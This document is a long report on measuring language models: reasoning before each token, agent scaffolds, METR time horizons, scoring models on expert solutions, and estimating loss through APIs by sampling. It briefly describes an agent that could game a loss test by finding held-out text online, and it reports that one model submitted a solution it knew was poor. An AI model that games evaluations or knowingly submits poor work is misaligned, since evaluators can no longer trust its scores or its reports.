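The two sides are equal only if every thought leads to the same probability for y. Suppose that half of a model's thoughts give the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The true probability is 0.5, a loss of one bit, but the average loss after a single thought is 1.74 bits. Averaging the probabilities from several thoughts before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. In this example, the expected loss is 1.37 bits with two thoughts and 1.16 with four.

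These bounds are also achievable file sizes. If the compressor and decompressor run the same model with the same random seed, they generate identical chains of thought, so the file only has to encode the text.

The obstacle to letting a model reason before it predicts each token is the amount of computation required. The July 2026 test set that Tan and colleagues used contains up to 25 million tokens. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each one would have to generate up to 25 billion tokens, whereas an ordinary loss measurement only requires the model to read the text once.

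Reasoning models also tend to put almost all the probability on one answer. If a model predicts "steps" this way and the next word is something else, the loss on that word can be dozens of bits. Mixing the prediction made after thinking with the immediate one limits this loss. With a weight of 90% on the immediate prediction and 10% on the later one, the loss can exceed that of the immediate prediction alone by at most about 0.15 bits per token. But the 10% weight also limits how much the loss falls when thinking finds the right token.

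### Training a model to reason about the next token

Dong and colleagues counted how often the model's final answer was right instead of using probabilities. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by reinforcement learning on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. At each chosen point in the text, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it matched the beginning of the true continuation and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

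The test set was 200 held-out samples from OmniMATH. The researchers left out tokens that the original model found easy and grouped the rest by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability. The table gives the share of tokens each model predicted correctly:

| Model and method | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, immediate | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
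| Original model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before the training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse. This was partly because the model misinterpreted the task, since changing only the wording of the instructions could double its accuracy from 3% to 6%. Prompting an existing reasoning model to reason before each token, without this training, could therefore make it look much less capable than it is.

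After training, the model beat the original's immediate predictions by three to four points in every group and matched those of the 32-billion-parameter version. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from thinking, because the trained model had also practised on other OmniMATH solutions and the original had not. A comparison with a model given ordinary next-token training on the same solutions would separate the two effects. The gain is also in accuracy, which can improve while loss gets worse if the model becomes too confident in its mistakes.

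Dong and colleagues also gave the original model ordinary next-token training on the same text, but they report its effect only on reasoning problems. The original model's score fell from 51.2% to 10.7% after this training, while the score of the model trained to reason about tokens rose to 56.3%. There were only 200 test questions, so the five-point gain is uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Next-token training directly lowers loss on the training text, so here the usual way to reduce loss sharply reduced an ability that loss doesn't measure.

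Two later papers changed the reward. *RLP* (2025) rewards a thought by how much it raises the log probability of the true next token, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8 saves three bits, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of text instead of the next token. One thought then covers many tokens, so an evaluation done this way could take much less compute.

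### Which tokens benefit from thinking?

Thinking can help only when the text so far contains information that the model can't use immediately, as with the multiplication. But in one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a lesson on the magnitude of vectors breaks off after the words "go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three fit, and if they are equally likely, the right one takes 1.58 bits to encode no matter how long the model thinks.

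The trained model improved on the original accuracy by a relative 8% in the group with the lowest entropy threshold, 14% in the middle group and 16% in the highest. That suggests thinking helps somewhat more with difficult tokens, but high entropy can mean either that the answer takes work or that the writer had a free choice. The MMLU-Pro results are better evidence, since the large gains came in subjects that involve calculation.

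The reward in *RLP* could be a more direct way to answer the question. On held-out text, it would measure how many bits thinking saves at each token. The average saving would probably be small on ordinary prose, even for a model that reasons very well. If one token in 200 depends on a calculation and thinking saves five bits there, the average saving is 0.025 bits per token, or about 1% of a loss of two bits per token.

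### One model in several scaffolds

An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The scaffold is the program that runs this loop and provides the tools. The same weights, with the same loss, can get different scores depending on the scaffold, the tools and how many tokens the agent may use.

Giving the model its tools during a loss measurement wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with a web browser could find the held-out article online and copy it. Its loss would then be close to zero however well or badly it predicts unfamiliar text.

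How much the scaffold matters is disputed. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds made by Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than from better models. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared both products with its own general-purpose scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an agent completes in half of its attempts.

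METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, alternates between taking an action and reading the result. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can start extra agents to search code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions.

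METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance by recalculating the time horizons on thousands of random resamples of its data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result.

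This is good evidence against a large advantage for Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks, but it covers only two models, both working without a user. People usually run these products interactively and correct the agent along the way. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The best scaffold may also depend on the model, since METR's preliminary results favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. All four scaffolds provide tools and repeated turns, so the comparison doesn't show how much these improve a model's performance.

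### How small errors add up

Small differences in per-step reliability matter much more in long tasks. If any mistake fails the task and mistakes are independent, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% of steps raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

The corresponding change in loss is tiny. Suppose the task has 100 steps and each takes 200 bits to encode, for a total of 20,000 bits. Raising the probability of the correct action from 0.99 to 0.999 at every step saves 1.3 bits in total, less than 0.01%. No published comparison of models by loss is precise enough to reliably detect such a small difference.

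Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is

$$(1-e(1-r))^n$$

| Mistakes per step | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

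An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Repairs take extra steps, but at one mistake per 100 steps they add only modestly to the total. Loss on finished articles is a poor measure of a model's ability to repair mistakes, because writers have usually removed the mistakes from them.

Agents can't undo some mistakes, and they sometimes notice a mistake without fixing it. METR describes a task with a limited number of queries in which Opus 4.5 repeatedly used up most of them with an automated script that didn't print the results. In another run, it followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

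The assumption that mistakes are independent is also wrong. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If random slips at a constant rate were the only cause of failure, all six runs would have the same result on only a few percent of these tasks.

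GPT-5 more likely failed the tasks it never completed because it lacked some necessary skill. Retrying those tasks would not help much, and neither would a slightly lower error rate on everything else. Average loss can't distinguish a model with a few such gaps from one that is a little less reliable everywhere.

### Where time horizons stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced time horizons because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to an agent's results:

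$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, at which the success rate is 50%.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update adds tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Progress on work that requires judgement is less impressive. Models designed evaluations for METR staff,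 who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may be limited to tasks like programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers for reinforcement learning. Any part of the speed-up that comes from post-training and longer reasoning would not show up in the base models' loss.

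Time horizons also have measurement problems. In January, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It stressed that the figure is the amount of human work an agent can replace, not how long the agent can run by itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

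Equal ratios of time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis raised the same problem about loss.

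The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how poorly a horizon on one set of tasks carries over to another. They don't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the companies measured different work in different ways.

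### Scoring models on expert solutions

Much of the trouble with loss comes from the choice of text and from counting every token equally. Patel and colleagues propose measuring how well a model predicts each step of an expert's worked solution to a problem, giving more weight to the tokens that matter. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still predict the crucial step well when given the steps before it, so the method can detect progress before any benchmark score rises.

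For each token t of the solution, the method calculates a measure of agreement $m_t$ and a weight $w_t$, and then takes the weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The measure can be one of ten options, including log loss, the rank of the expert's token, and whether that token was among the model's top one, two, three or five. The weights can be set in eight ways, for example to favour rare tokens or tokens where the model is uncertain. Together these make 80 possible scores, all from a single reading of the solution.

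Suppose an extract has four tokens. The model's first choice matches the expert's at three of them, where its uncertainty is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and differs at the fourth, where its uncertainty is 0.5. Plain accuracy is 75%, but accuracy weighted by uncertainty is only 50%, because the model missed the token where it was most uncertain, which carries half the total weight.

The main experiment used the same 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks on which loss on web text had done poorly. The models have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Three strong open models wrote the expert solutions, and the researchers used the last 1,000 tokens of each without removing those that reached a wrong answer. The researchers learned how to choose or combine the 80 scores from the known results on four benchmarks, using 60% of the models, and then predicted the ranking of all 18 models on the other two. They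 repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks:

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single score | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three scores | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 scores | 0.81 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.81 means the method ranks about 81% of model pairs correctly, compared with about 62% for loss on web text. On olympiad programming, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.78.

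Weighted loss on expert solutions did no better than loss on web pages, so changing the text was evidently not enough. The score selected most often was the share of tokens where the model's top-ranked token matched the expert's, with rare tokens given more weight. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that ranks were a better guide than perplexity for chat models.

The result of 0.81 is less general than it appears. Two of the six benchmarks are mathematics competitions and three are exams in academic subjects, so when one benchmark was left out of the training set, a similar one usually remained. The models used to train the method were also among those it ranked. Unlike plain loss, the method needs benchmark scores for some models before it can rank others. Patel and colleagues note that no single score works best in every setting.

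The choice of experts could also bias the results. One of the three came from the Qwen family, and a model trained on text by one of the experts might predict that expert's solutions well without being better at solving problems. Averaging over three experts reduces this risk, and human-written solutions would largely avoid it. The method needs only the solution text from the experts, so leading commercial models can fill that role, but it needs detailed probabilities from the models under test.

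Two other experiments show that the approach also works beyond finished reasoning models. In one, models with 4 to 90 million parameters were used to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best one-billion-parameter model. The most accurate score ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Matching that accuracy by testing the small models directly on benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times more compute.

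The other experiment used the new method to predict the final benchmark scores of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss. Predictions from loss were more accurate on three of the ten benchmarks. On one of these, a set of easy science questions, they were off by 0.1 points, while the new method was off by 4.9.

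### Has anyone compared loss with agent scores?

Patel and colleagues haven't tested their method on agents. Patel (2026) argues in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, a summary of the work, that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to obtain than a full test environment. That is an advantage for evaluating agents, whose tests are slow and expensive to run. But an agent can reach the same result in many good ways, and a model that would choose a different one from the expert may score low because it predicts the expert's actions badly.

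A model scored on an expert's record also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Evaluators could partly correct for this by collecting records in which an expert makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, and then scoring the model on the tokens where the recovery begins. This would still test whether the model recognises someone else's mistake rather than its own.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting agent scores, none of which uses loss. Some predict the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, either a common factor behind many benchmark scores or a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Shen and colleagues related pretraining loss to results after reinforcement learning, but they used chess puzzles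 and mathematics problems, not tasks with tools.

Researchers could directly compare base-model loss with agent scores for some open models. METR has measured time horizons for DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models, and their developers have released base versions whose loss anyone can measure on recent text. The sample would be small, and the models' post-training differs, so a weak correlation would be hard to interpret. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading commercial agents, because the developers release neither the base models nor their loss.

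## Estimating loss through an API: partial log probabilities and sampling

Outsiders can use most leading commercial models only through an API, an interface that takes text and returns the model's reply. How well they can measure loss depends on what else the API returns:

- With prompt log probabilities, the API returns the log probability of every token in a text the user supplies. The loss is their average with the sign reversed.
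- With output log probabilities, it returns them only for tokens the model generates, usually along with the k most likely alternatives at each position. An evaluator can recover most of the loss by querying one position at a time.
- With text alone, an evaluator has to estimate probabilities by sampling the same position repeatedly.

Even a perfect measurement gives the loss of the post-trained model, which is usually higher on ordinary text than its base version's.

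### What providers offer in late 2026

Prompt log probabilities are easy to get for models with open weights. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) tested whether small models could tell original abstracts from altered ones, taking the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Each model ran locally in llama.cpp, which returned the abstract with its log probabilities. The calculation excluded the one extra token that llama.cpp generated. According to *Perplexity*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's evaluation tool Inspect supports prompt log probabilities only for models served with vLLM, a program for running open models, either directly or through Amazon SageMaker.

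Some companies that host open models have a similar feature. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* lists an option to repeat the prompt in the reply and another to return the five most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create completion* lists the same two options for three old models, including the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. Evaluators should check that any such service returns log probabilities for the repeated prompt.

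OpenAI's chat interface provides log probabilities only for output tokens, with at most 20 alternatives per position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. They are unavailable while a model is reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log probability settings unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI says it will shut down several older models that don't reason, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027.

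Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google's reference documentation describes scores for response tokens and doesn't mention the prompt. Support has been unreliable in newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted an error message saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support the feature, which had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, but still getting them from 2.5 Flash. A third user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface had no settings for log probabilities.

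Anthropic's Claude API returns only text, according to a survey of closed models in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025).

Many hosts of open models also return no log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities for a generated token. Among the providers that did, Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure gave five alternative tokens, xAI gave eight, and the others gave 20. An evaluator who needs prompt log probabilities for an open model may therefore have to run it on rented hardware.

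### A test case in Sinhala

Output log probabilities are easy to mistake for prompt log probabilities. *SIPAKosa* (Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke, 2026) compared ten models on three sets of 1,024 sentences from Buddhist and general texts in Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Four OpenAI models had perplexities between 1.08 and 1.77, while the open models had perplexities between 3.26 and 189.67.

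According to the paper's appendix, the researchers sent each sentence to OpenAI's API, requested log probabilities, and treated the returned values as the sentence's log probabilities. But OpenAI's chat interface returns log probabilities for the model's reply, so the calculation would give the perplexity of the reply, not of the sentence. The appendix also mentions a field called "prompt_logprobs", which exists in vLLM but not in OpenAI's chat interface.

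The main text describes a different method, in which the researchers had the OpenAI models judge the linguistic quality of each sentence and used the models' confidence in their responses as a proxy. This confidence doesn't measure the loss on the sentence either, because a model can judge a sentence to be well written with high confidence even if it assigns the sentence a low probability.

The scores are implausible as perplexities of the sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are directly comparable. On Buddhist Sinhala, their scores of 1.09 and 1.56 would mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo encodes the text in only a fifth as many bits as GPT-4 Turbo, its much stronger successor. Post-training can change the ranking of similar models, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The comparison is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's models predict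 Sinhala better than the open ones. Evaluators can catch this mistake by checking that the returned tokens, joined together, reproduce the text they supplied.

### Querying one position at a time

Output log probabilities can still give the loss on a supplied text. The evaluator sends the text up to a given position, requests a single token and looks for the true next token among the returned alternatives. The evaluator then adds the true token to the text, whichever token the model generated, and repeats this at the next position.

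If the true token is in the list, its loss is exact. If it is missing, its probability p can't be higher than that of the last token in the list, $p_k$. It also can't be higher than R, the probability left over after adding up the whole list. So

$$-\log_2 p \;\ge\; -\log_2 \min(p_k,\,R)$$

This bounds the loss only from below, because p could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose an API returns the 20 most likely tokens, which have a total probability of 0.97, and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.002. The leftover probability is 0.03, but a token missing from the list can't be more likely than the last one on it, so its probability is at most 0.002 and its loss is at least 8.97 bits. If the 20 probabilities added up to 0.9995 instead, the leftover probability of 0.0005 would be the tighter limit, and the loss would be at least 10.97 bits.

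Getting an estimate instead of a bound requires an assumption about how the leftover probability is divided among the missing tokens, known as the tail. These are three possibilities for a leftover probability of 0.03:

| Assumption | Loss on the missing token |
|---|---|
| As likely as the 20th token (the bound) | 8.97 bits |
| Probability falls with rank as a power law | 11.6 bits on average |
| 100,000 missing tokens, all equally likely | 21.7 bits |

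The power law starts from the 20th token's probability and has an exponent of about 2.3, so the probabilities of the missing tokens add up to 0.03. The average loss calculated from it assumes that these tokens occur as often as the model predicts.

The choice can matter a lot. If 2% of a text's tokens are missing from the lists and the example is typical of them, assuming an equal division instead of using the bound adds 0.25 bits per token, which is an eighth of a loss of 2 bits per token. Evaluators can choose better by studying the tails of open models, whose full distributions are available, though a closed model's tail may have a different shape.

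Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, measured the leftover probability on 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The median was below 0.0001 with only ten alternatives. But tuned models predict their own output much more confidently than human writing. The median is also a poor guide to the uncertain positions that contribute most to the loss.

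Moslonka and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the entropy that a short list leaves out, by dividing the leftover probability equally among the remaining tokens. In the example, with 100,000 remaining tokens, the limit is 0.65 bits. Entropy is the model's expected loss when the next token is drawn from the model's own predictions, so this limit doesn't apply to the loss on text from another source.

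A bias setting may reveal the probability of a token missing from the list the API returns. OpenAI's chat interface lets users add a number b to a token's score before sampling, which multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by $e^b$. A bias of 5 multiplies them by 148. If the token then appears in the list with a probability of 0.03, its original probability was about 0.0002. This works only if the API includes the bias in the log probabilities it returns, which evaluators can test on a token whose probability they already know.

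### Estimating probabilities from samples

If an API returns only text, the simplest method is to request the next token m times and use the share of correct tokens as the estimate of p. This often fails for unlikely tokens. With p = 0.01 and 100 samples, the true token never appears in

$$(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 37\%$$

of cases. The estimated probability is then zero and the loss is infinite, which makes the average over the whole text infinite too.

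Counting a token that never appears in the samples as half an occurrence keeps its estimated loss finite. But with 100 samples, every such token gets an estimated loss of 7.6 bits, whether its true loss is 6.6 bits (p = 0.01) or 19.9 bits (p = 0.000001). Two models that differ mainly in how they treat rare tokens could therefore get almost the same score.

Published tests of sampling have used it for other purposes. Radvand and colleagues tested whether a particular model had written a text by comparing the text's loss under the model with the loss expected if the model had written it. When they estimated the probabilities from 1,000 samples, detection worked nearly as well as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings may need more samples. A detector only has to separate two groups of texts, so it can succeed even if its loss estimates are somewhat wrong.

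In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether one model derives from another. Because models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, the researchers check whether a suspected copy tends to assign higher likelihoods to examples that the original model was trained on later. They note that the test also works when log probabilities are unavailable, if the investigator first estimates them from the copy's predictions.

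Their test depends only on how the examples rank within one model, so it tolerates errors that shift all the estimates in the same direction. Comparing loss between models is more sensitive to such errors, because the error from unseen tokens may differ from model to model. Their technique of subtracting an independent model's log likelihood for the same text is useful for both purposes, because it removes much of the variation caused by some texts being easier to predict.

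### Inverse binomial sampling

Inverse binomial sampling avoids infinite estimates by varying the number of samples. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma analysed it in 2020 as a way to fit models that researchers can simulate but whose probabilities they can't calculate. The evaluator keeps drawing a next token from the same context until the true one appears. If this happens on draw K, the estimated loss in nats is

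$$S=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{K-1}$$

The estimate is 0 if the first draw is correct, 1 if the second is, and 1.5 if the third is. Individual estimates are crude, but their average is exactly right. The term 1/j is part of the sum only if the first j draws all miss, which has a probability of (1 − p)^j. The expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}=-\ln p$$

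where the last step is the standard series for the logarithm.

The variance follows in a similar way. The terms 1/i and 1/j are both part of the sum with a probability of (1 − p) raised to the larger of i and j. Adding up all the pairs gives the average of S², and subtracting (ln p)² leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The standard deviation is thus at most 1.28 nats, or 1.85 bits, however unlikely the token is. That is a large error for one token, but averaging over a text reduces it. With independent draws for 10,000 tokens, the standard error is at most 0.0185 bits per token, or about 0.005 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes. A single run per position is therefore precise enough to distinguish most models.

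The drawback is the number of draws, which averages 1/p for a token with probability p. If the text followed the model's own predictions, that token would occur with frequency p, so every token in the vocabulary would add exactly one draw to the average. The expected number of draws per position would then equal the size of the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Extremely rare tokens would account for nearly all of these draws.

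Evaluators can limit the cost by stopping after M draws if the true token hasn't appeared and recording 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The average estimate is then too low because it omits the terms of the series after the Mth. With a limit of 1,000 draws, no token's estimated loss can exceed 10.8 bits.

The bias setting can also reduce the number of samples needed, since OpenAI documents that it takes effect before sampling. A bias of 7 raises a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.1, so the token appears after about ten draws on average instead of 10,000. The evaluator can estimate the raised probability and convert it back, but has to know the model's tokens and trust that the bias works exactly as described. OpenAI warns that the effect of the bias varies between models.

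### The cost of 10,000 tokens

The number of draws depends on how many tokens in the text the model finds very unlikely. In this invented text of 10,000 tokens, the true loss is 2.18 bits per token:

| Probability of the true token | Number of tokens | Draws per token, no limit | Draws per token, limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 1,500 | 50 | 50 |
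| 0.001 | 400 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 100,000 | 995 |
| Total draws | | 10.5 million | 448,000 |

Without a limit, the rarest 1% of tokens take up 95% of the draws. A limit of 1,000 draws reduces the total by a factor of 23 and lowers the average estimate to 2.11 bits, about 3% too low. Taking 100 samples at every position would require more draws, a million in total, and still give about 660 tokens an infinite loss.

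OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 samples per call, which greatly reduces the number of calls. If the text consists of ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Calls with one draw each | Calls with up to 128 draws each |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log probabilities | 10 | |
| Output log probabilities | 10,000 | |
| 100 samples per position | 1 million | 10,000 |
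| Inverse binomial, limit of 1,000 | 448,000 | 12,600 |
| Inverse binomial, no limit | 10.5 million | 91,000 |

Every call must include the preceding text, so input can be a large part of the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With an average context of 500 tokens, 448,000 separate calls would cost about $2,240 for input, before any discount for repeated prompts. GPT-6 Astra also generates reasoning tokens before every reply, which OpenAI charges for as output. At 200 reasoning tokens per draw, they would add about $4,500.

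### Why the estimates can still be wrong

These calculations assume that the evaluator can ask for the next token of plain text and that the API draws it from the model's unaltered distribution. Chat interfaces often violate the first assumption. Inspect's documentation recommends sending raw text without a chat template, because the markers around messages distort the log probabilities. OpenAI's chat interface accepts only messages, so the evaluator must ask the model to continue a text. The model may instead start with an introduction or repeat the last few words. If it does so in 5% of replies but otherwise predicts the text as before, the measured loss rises by 0.07 bits per token.

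Altered sampling settings affect text-only estimates most. A contributor to the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that OpenAI had fixed the top_p setting at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. The model then samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. A token outside that group never appears, so inverse binomial sampling for it would never end without a limit. Tokens inside the group appear slightly too often, which lowers their measured loss by up to 0.03 bits.

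A temperature other than 1 also distorts sampled frequencies. Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's API and vLLM typically calculate log probabilities from the model's original scores, whatever the temperature. The log probabilities they return would therefore still be correct. OpenAI doesn't accept temperature or top_p settings while GPT-6 models are reasoning, so users can't set either one to the value that sampling requires.

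An evaluator who doesn't know the tokenizer can't easily tell where each token ends. Cutting the text in the middle of a token gives the model an unusual prompt, and it may predict the rest badly. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can cut only between words and count how often the model's continuation starts with the correct next word. The resulting loss can still be converted to bits per byte, because the conversion requires only the size of the text. But whole words are less likely than single tokens, so they need more draws. A word made of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, takes about 100 draws, compared with 20 if the evaluator samples the tokens separately.

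With a reasoning model, sampling measures the loss after thinking. Each draw consists of one chain of thought and the prediction that follows it, so the share of correct predictions estimates the probability averaged over all possible thoughts. Inverse binomial sampling therefore gives an unbiased estimate of a loss that nobody can calculate directly. The number of samples needed could be enormous if the model is confident in a different continuation.

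Evaluators can first test the whole procedure on several open models by hiding their log probabilities, querying them through the same kind of chat interface and comparing the estimated losses with the exact losses on plain text. If the estimated and exact losses rank the models differently, the method is unlikely to rank closed models correctly.

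## Indirect measures for closed models: scored forecasts and recall of rare facts

Evaluators can avoid repeatedly sampling a closed model's next token by giving the model a task it answers in ordinary text, such as guessing the next word, forecasting the end of an equation or recalling an obscure date. These methods work through any chat interface, but none of them recovers the model's loss.

### Shannon's guessing game with a chat model

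In Shannon's guessing game, the number of guesses a player needs for each letter gives bounds on the entropy of the text. In one run, the player guessed 79 of 102 symbols correctly on the first try and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five guesses.

A chat model could play the same game with words. The evaluator would supply the text up to some point, ask for the next word, and ask again after each wrong guess. Asking for a ranked list of 20 guesses in one reply would take fewer queries. If the right word isn't on the list, the evaluator would have to spell it out in some fixed code and add those bits to the total.

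Shannon's upper bound holds even if the model orders its guesses badly, as long as it always makes the same guesses in the same context. The lower bound requires an ideal guesser, and a chat model is not one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that training a model to predict guarantees nothing beyond its top guess, so its second and third guesses need not be the next most probable words.

The guess counts can also differ from the model's loss because, like token ranks, they don't reflect overconfidence. The game may therefore measure what a tuned model can predict more fairly than loss does, but it is a poor way to estimate the loss.

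Evaluators can check how the bounds from Shannon's guessing game relate to loss by simulating the game with a model whose probabilities they know. Mahoney did this in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* with a small neural network that learns as it reads. On a Thomas Hardy novel, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character and the true loss was 2.06, 62% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. On the first 10,000 characters alone, when the network had learned little, the loss was 91% of the way to the upper bound.

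The loss thus moved towards the lower bound as the model improved. If a closed model's bounds were 0.4 and 0.8 bits, assuming that its loss lay 62% of the way from the lower bound to the upper would give an estimate of 0.65 bits. The true loss of a better model might be only 50% of the way, at 0.60 bits. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

No published study appears to have had closed chat models play the full guessing game on new text. Scheibner and colleagues used open models that return the probability of every token, so they could calculate the code length directly. The closest study is Nikolić's *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), which prompts closed models for exactly one next word. But it scores only the first guess and uses famous texts that the models have probably memorised.

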